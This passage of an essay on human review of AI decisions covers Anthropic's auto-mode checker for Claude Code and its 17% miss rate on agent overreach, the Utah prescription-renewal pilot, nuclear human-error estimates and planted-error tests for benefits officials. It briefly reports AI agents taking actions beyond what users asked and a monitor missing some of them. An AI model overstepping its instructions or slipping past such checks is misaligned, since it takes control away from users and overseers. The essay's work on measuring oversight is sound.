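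The second is auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic tested the complete checker on real actions. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones and missed 17% of those in which an agent had overstepped, so *d* was about 83% and *f* about 0.4%. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

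A detection rate of 83% would be very good for a human reviewer, but we can't tell whether the checker is better than users at catching bad actions, because Anthropic's 93% approval figure doesn't measure how many they catch. The checker clearly improves on a user who approves everything or has turned the prompts off, since that user catches nothing. It could be worse than review by a careful engineer working on a system that handles payments, and Anthropic didn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The checker may also misread an instruction in the same way as the agent it is checking.

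A wrong block does little harm here, because the agent can usually try a safer approach or ask the user. At the benefits office, a wrong override may leave a family without money. A checker for coding actions can therefore block an action on weaker evidence than a benefits official should need for an override.

In auto mode, the user gives up decision support for most individual actions and becomes more of a monitor. Many users make a similar change without it. In a February 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong, which may be a better use of their attention.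 But users decide for themselves when to make this change, and nothing ensures that they have seen enough of the agent's mistakes to know what to look for.

The companies set stricter rules for consequential decisions. OpenAI tells users in its terms for ChatGPT's agent not to make automated decisions about matters such as credit, employment or housing without human involvement, and not to automate stock trading. An agent could therefore gather a loan applicant's documents without asking permission for each search, but a person would still have to decide on the loan. This is similar to Singapore's advice to require human approval only for significant steps.

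### Removing review in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

Some organisations treat decision support as a trial period. A person approves every case at first, and the system may act alone once it has performed well enough. In January 2026, Utah announced such a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state waived some of its usual rules for the pilot.

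A patient pays about $4 and answers questions about their health and medicines. The system can renew about 190 common drugs, but not injections, often misused painkillers or drugs for attention deficit disorder. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class without a physician's approval, though it is supposed to refer doubtful cases to a physician.

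The argument for the pilot is that delay also harms patients. Someone who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets, and a renewal is usually simpler than a first prescription because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose. But the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients and physicians, and the consumer group Public Citizen said that AI should not renew prescriptions autonomously. One reason for concern is that a patient's kidneys may have deteriorated since the doctor chose the dose.

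Doctronic's main evidence at the launch was a comparison of 500 urgent care cases, in which its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. This is encouraging but doesn't resolve the critics' concerns. Urgent care differs from renewing long-term drugs, and a plan that matches a clinician's can still be wrong. The comparison also doesn't show how often the system would notice that a long-standing prescription had become dangerous. Measuring that requires results from the renewals themselves, including what happened to patients afterwards.

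The 250 reviews can provide some of this evidence, but mainly about common errors. If physicians find no mistakes in 250 renewals and would have noticed every one, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If the system makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 1,000, there is only a 22% chance that the first 250 will include one. If physicians notice 60% of such mistakes, the chance that they find one before the system starts acting alone falls to 14%.

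A class may also contain several drugs with different risks, so physicians might see very few renewals of a particular one. They could learn more from the same amount of work if more of the cases they reviewed involved rarer drugs, kidney disease or patients who take many medicines. The benefits office would similarly need to review more claims from self-employed applicants and carers before it let its system decide them.

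The organisation also should not stop reviewing after a certain number of cases unless the system has met a standard for its errors. It should set that standard in advance, keep checking a sample after full review ends, and return to full review if the model or the patients change. If the developer replaced the underlying model after the 250th renewal, physicians would have approved only the old system.

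The large AI companies' terms could also limit such pilots. OpenAI's policy covers medical actions, so a company that built a similar service on OpenAI's models would need an exception from OpenAI before it stopped human review. Anthropic waives human review for approving insurance coverage of care a clinician has ordered, but its exemptions don't mention prescription renewals.

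## How can an organisation show that its reviewers are good enough?

An organisation can hide known errors among its reviewers' ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers catch. The laws and company policies that require human review don't require such a count.

### Should the evidence come before the system?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green thinks most of the evidence is against this assumption. If so, the policies themselves do harm, because an agency can win acceptance for a flawed system by promising that a person will check it, and that person then takes much of the blame for flaws that remain.

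In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because the score couldn't determine the sentence by itself. The court required warnings about the score's limits, but it didn't ask for evidence that judges could recognise a wrong score.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, running experiments if nobody else has. The agency could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed its case. If the experiments went badly, the agency would have to change the oversight or give up the system.

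Demanding proof first has drawbacks. An experiment takes staff and months that a small council may not have, and applicants stay in the old queue while it runs. The supplier may also replace the model before the results arrive, leaving them out of date. Demanding proof also holds the new arrangement to a standard that the old one never met. If officials working without AI make 400 wrong decisions in every 10,000 and nobody has ever counted them, a rule that blocks any change until there is proof also lets errors continue at that rate.

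The office can avoid some of these drawbacks by having the system record recommendations before launch that nobody sees, while officials decide as usual. This harms no one and shows how often the system and the officials are each wrong. The office can then try a limited launch with planted errors. Green's order of steps seems right for decisions that can leave someone unable to pay the rent, but excessive for a tool that sorts the post.

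### How safety engineers count a human check

Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident have had to put numbers on human checks for decades. Many use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The handbook estimates how often a checker misses somebody else's error:

| Type of check | Errors missed | Errors caught |
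|---|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 10% | 90% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% | 80% |
| One-off check when something has alerted the checker | 5% | 95% |
| Check that involves active work, such as taking a measurement | 1% | 99% |
| Check by the other member of a two-person team, or by a second checker | 50% | 50% |

The handbook gives each of these figures an uncertainty factor of five in both directions, so the 10% in the top row could be as low as 2% or as high as 50%.

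The bottom row is so much worse because people who work together tend to make the same mistakes or rely on each other. THERP calls this dependence. According to Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a second person who would almost never fail alone will fail 5% of the time after a colleague's error if dependence is low, 15% if it is moderate and 50% if it is high. For people who fail more often, the handbook has formulas. If *N* is the chance that the checker would fail when working independently, then:

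chance of failure under high dependence = (1 + *N*) / 2

An official who would miss 10% of wrong refusals when working independently would therefore miss 55% under high dependence. The formula caps the detection rate at 50%, however good the official is.

Bell and Swain analyse a small leak of reactor coolant, in which one operator handles the controls while another directs a colleague by telephone. They assume, based on judgement rather than measurement, that the operator on the telephone catches about half of the errors made by the operator at the controls.

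Underestimating how much reviewers' errors depend on each other makes a safeguard look much stronger than it is. A 1975 reactor safety study assumed that three operators, each with a 10% chance of error, would all fail only about once in 1,000 times, as if their errors were independent. In its 1980 draft of the handbook, the NRC said this might be too optimistic, though a more cautious method hardly changed the study's result.

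In a case described in NRC training slides, a patient received 2,700 centigray of radiation instead of 1,800 because staff forgot to change the helmet that shapes the beam. The clinic then had a physician, a physicist and a nurse check each shot, and put larger labels on the helmets so that staff could read them on a screen. According to the slides, double and triple checks add relatively little because people rely on one another, especially when errors are rare.

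Chemical plants often use layer of protection analysis, which counts the independent safeguards between a fault and an accident. Analysts typically assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. They count the operator's response as a safeguard only if the alarm is clear, the response is simple and written down, there is enough time to respond, and the company trains its operators and can audit the safeguard. The alarm also can't depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem.

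### How far the engineers' figures apply to AI review

The conditions apply to AI review better than the numbers do. A benefits official who checks a recommendation against the same outdated tax record the system used isn't an independent safeguard, so a chemical engineer would not count that check.

The office would be wrong, though, to copy the handbook's 90% detection rate for routine checks into its risk register. Most of the handbook's data concern people following instructions, such as whether somebody closed a valve. Bell and Swain acknowledge that there was little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making, which are most of what a benefits official has to catch. Their basic error rates also assume experienced staff and normal working conditions. Under moderately high stress, they double the rates for simple steps and multiply them by five for tasks that involve decisions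 or keeping track of several things.

The figures weren't well founded even for nuclear plants. According to the NRC's draft, hardly anyone had recorded error rates there, so the handbook's figures were extrapolations from other industries, weapons work and laboratory experiments. The draft mentions researchers who multiplied laboratory error rates by 0.008 to get rates for maintenance work. When the NRC later compared estimates from a shortened version of THERP with operators' examination results, the estimates were off by a factor of two on average.

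The checker figures also leave out wrong overrides. A checker who wrongly thinks a valve is closed can look again, usually with little trouble, but an official who wrongly changes an approval to a refusal has harmed somebody.

In hospitals, the checks staff carry out can differ greatly from the checks that rules require. *Independent Double Checks*, from the US medication safety institute ISMP, cites studies in which such checks found up to 95% of errors. But *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (Human Reliability, 2024) describes a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of mandatory double checks, and only 1% were truly independent. Mandatory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, perhaps because they took those checks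 more seriously, or because careful nurses did more of them.

In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) found similar problems at a British nuclear operator. Two-person checks had become a habit, and staff assumed that somebody else would notice any error. The paper contrasts how managers intend work to be done with how staff do it. In one example, two people are supposed to check that it is safe to move hazardous material, but one does the check while the other watches. The record would show two people whether or not both had done the check.

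### A test with planted errors

The benefits office therefore has to measure its own officials. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the test has to count the harm officials add as well as the errors they catch. The office could proceed as follows:

1. Set the standard before the test. In the earlier example, the limit was 350 wrong decisions in 10,000 after review. The office should also require review to beat the system working alone.
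2. Measure the system's error rate. Specialists decide a random sample of 1,000 real applications without seeing the recommendations, and the office compares the answers. Planted errors can't supply this number, because the office chooses how many to plant.
3. Plant errors in ordinary work. The office adds 100 files with wrong recommendations to a batch of 10,000. An official who decides 25 files a day then meets one about every four days.
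4. Check what officials do to correct recommendations. Every wrong override is an override, so specialists can re-examine the 300 or so files where officials departed from the system instead of all 10,000. They shouldn't know which answer came from the official.
5. Record a first judgement on a sample. For 500 of the files that specialists also decide, the software hides the recommendation until the official has entered a provisional decision. These files don't count towards the ordinary detection rate, since judging first may change how people review.
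6. Break the results down by type of error and by group of applicants, such as carers or the self-employed.
7. Repeat the test regularly, and whenever the model, the rules or the officials' workload changes.

Planting errors saves a lot of work. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, specialists would have to re-examine about 10,000 files to find 100 natural errors. With planted errors, officials spend about 17 extra hours on the 100 files, at ten minutes each. Specialists, who take 20 minutes per file, need about 430 hours for the sample and the overrides. That is roughly a quarter of the 1,670 hours officials spend on each batch of 10,000, but the office doesn't need to test every batch. A small council with 500 applications a year couldn't run this test alone and would have to pool results with others that use the same system in the same way.

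### What 40 out of 100 shows

Suppose officials catch 40 of the 100 planted errors. The best estimate of *d* is 40%, but with a different 100 files they might have caught 35 or 46. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 50%.

The office also finds that officials spoiled 1% of the correct recommendations. Review helps only if the system's error rate exceeds the earlier threshold of *f* / (*d* + *f*), which at the two ends of the interval is:

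- 0.01 / (0.50 + 0.01), or about 2%, if officials really catch 50%;
- 0.01 / (0.31 + 0.01), or about 3.1%, if they really catch 31%.

If the specialists found that the system was wrong in 5% of cases, review is worth having even at the pessimistic end of the interval. If it was wrong in 1%, the officials are making things worse. At 2.5%, the test can't show whether review helps. Planting 400 errors instead of 100 would roughly halve the width of the interval. If officials caught 160 of them, the threshold would lie between about 2.2% and 2.8%.

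The number of correct cases matters just as much. If a test used 100 wrong and 100 correct recommendations, and officials spoiled one of the correct ones, *f* would again be 1%, but its interval would run from 0.2% to 5.4%. Even if *d* were exactly 40%, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.4% to 12%. In the larger test, *f* comes from about 9,500 correct recommendations, and its interval is only 0.8% to 1.2%.

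Review can also be worth having but not good enough. With a system error rate of 5%, these officials leave about 395 wrong decisions in 10,000, as in the earlier table, and the limit is 350. To meet the limit without wrongly changing more correct outputs, they would have to catch about 49% of the system's errors.

The average may hide large differences between types of error:

| Planted error | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
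|---|---|---|---|
| Misread income figure | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55–82% |
| Overlooked exception for carers | 8 of 40 | 20% | 10–35% |
| Outdated tax record | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |

The overall 40% depends on how many errors of each type the office planted. If only a fifth of the system's real errors are misread figures, the detection rate in practice is about 30%. The office should therefore weight the results by the mix of errors that specialists found in the random sample.

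The table also shows that estimates for small groups are imprecise. If 20 of the planted errors concerned self-employed applicants and officials caught eight, the true detection rate for that group could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. The office would need to plant more errors in such files or combine several rounds of tests before claiming to protect everyone equally well.

For the same reason, it can't use the results to grade individuals. With 20 officials, each sees about five planted errors. An official who catches 40% of errors in the long run has an 8% chance of missing all five, so if all 20 were equally good, one or two would probably still catch none.

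### Making the test realistic without harming applicants

Planted errors should resemble the errors the system actually makes. The best source is the random sample, because it includes errors that no official or applicant noticed. Errors found through appeals are probably easier to spot than average. Each planted recommendation should also include the kind of explanation the system normally gives. If a tester changes "approve" to "refuse" but leaves an explanation that supports approval, officials can spot the contradiction without assessing the case.

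How often errors appear also affects how well reviewers catch them. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), people looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An office that puts 100 planted errors into a one-day training exercise will therefore probably overestimate how well its officials catch errors in their daily work.

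Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and afterwards displays a message that the weapon was a test. This puts no passengers at risk, because the weapon was never in the bag.

A planted refusal is more dangerous, because an official who misses it could send a refusal letter to a real family. The office can avoid this by using closed applications with new names and dates. Officials who try to phone the applicant should reach a tester who has the original answers; otherwise the test takes away one of their best ways to find errors. Somebody outside the team should keep the list of test files, block any letters or payments the files trigger, and exclude the files from the office's statistics and the supplier's training data.

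Officials will behave differently if they know they are being watched, a problem the NRC's draft raises about industrial experiments in general. The office still shouldn't hide the whole programme, since staff who discovered it could reasonably feel tricked. It can announce that planted errors will appear throughout the year without saying when or where. This may make officials more careful, which is welcome, but a good result may then not last if the office stops testing. Managers should also watch for officials who respond by overriding the system whenever they are in doubt.

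### What reviewers need in order to pass

Reviewers need time, information, authority and competence. Colorado's list of evidence is much the same. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different list, taken from Sterz and colleagues, which also includes self-control (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly.

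In their workshops, Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops didn't measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest that too little time can also reduce motivation. People who review Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts also have tight schedules and many cases, according to Green in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

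Watson and Sides add that checkers should know which failure they are supposed to prevent, work without interruptions, and use a short checklist that names the information to examine. If the check has to be independent, they say, the checker should do it at another time and place and use different sources.

An office that provides all this may still fail the test, and one with poor conditions may pass. The conditions are most useful for working out what went wrong, especially when the office also has officials' first judgements:

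| What the office finds | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Officials judge correctly at first, then follow wrong advice | The recommendation is too persuasive | Show the evidence before the recommendation, or instead of it |
| Officials are wrong both before and after the advice | They lack knowledge or evidence | Teach the missing rule, or give access to better records |
| Officials catch far fewer errors when the queue is long | Too little time | Fewer files per person |
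| Officials say afterwards that they had doubts but agreed anyway | Too little authority, or disagreeing takes more work | Ask for equal justification whether they agree or disagree |
| Officials catch many errors but spoil many correct outputs | They are too suspicious, or the rules are unclear | Clarify the rules and review overrides |

For the fourth problem, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a field in which reviewers justify the decision in their own words.

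### What to do if they fail

The cheapest response is usually to improve the working conditions and test again. If officials miss the exception for carers, an hour of training might raise *d* from 20% to 60% for that type of error. Increasing the time per file from ten minutes to fifteen is more expensive, adding about 830 hours for every 10,000 applications, so the office should try it with part of the team first and see whether detection improves.

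The office could also make the output less directive. The system might show the declared income next to the payslips and leave the conclusion to the official, instead of recommending refusal. This suits an office whose officials judge well on their own but worse once they see the advice. The system would save less time, however, and if officials are worse at the task than the system, removing its advice may cause more errors than it prevents.

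Narrowing the system's use may be enough. If the test shows that officials review housing benefit claims well but miss most errors in claims from the self-employed, the office could stop using the system for those claims. It could also divide cases by the system's confidence, provided it tests the officials again on the harder files they would receive. Another option is a better model. With the same officials, the office in the example would meet its limit of 350 if the system's error rate fell from 5% to about 4.2%.

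Sometimes the reviewers fail because the system is better than they are. The office could then automate the decisions, if the law allows it, and move the officials to auditing and appeals. But poor reviewers aren't in themselves a reason to automate. If the system has a 5% error rate, removing these officials would raise the number of wrong decisions from 395 to 500. The system has to meet the limit on its own, both for rare and severe errors and for each group of applicants. The audits should check random samples of decisions as well as appealed ones, and applicants may need payments while they wait for an appeal.

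If neither the officials with advice nor the system alone can meet the limit, the office should consider doing without the system. The officials' first judgements, made before they see the recommendation, show how they do unaided. Suppose these were wrong in 15 of the 500 files, or 300 in 10,000, compared with 395 in 10,000 with advice. The interval around the 300 runs from about 180 to 490, so the office would need several thousand such files to be confident of the difference. While it collects them, it can suspend recommendations to refuse.
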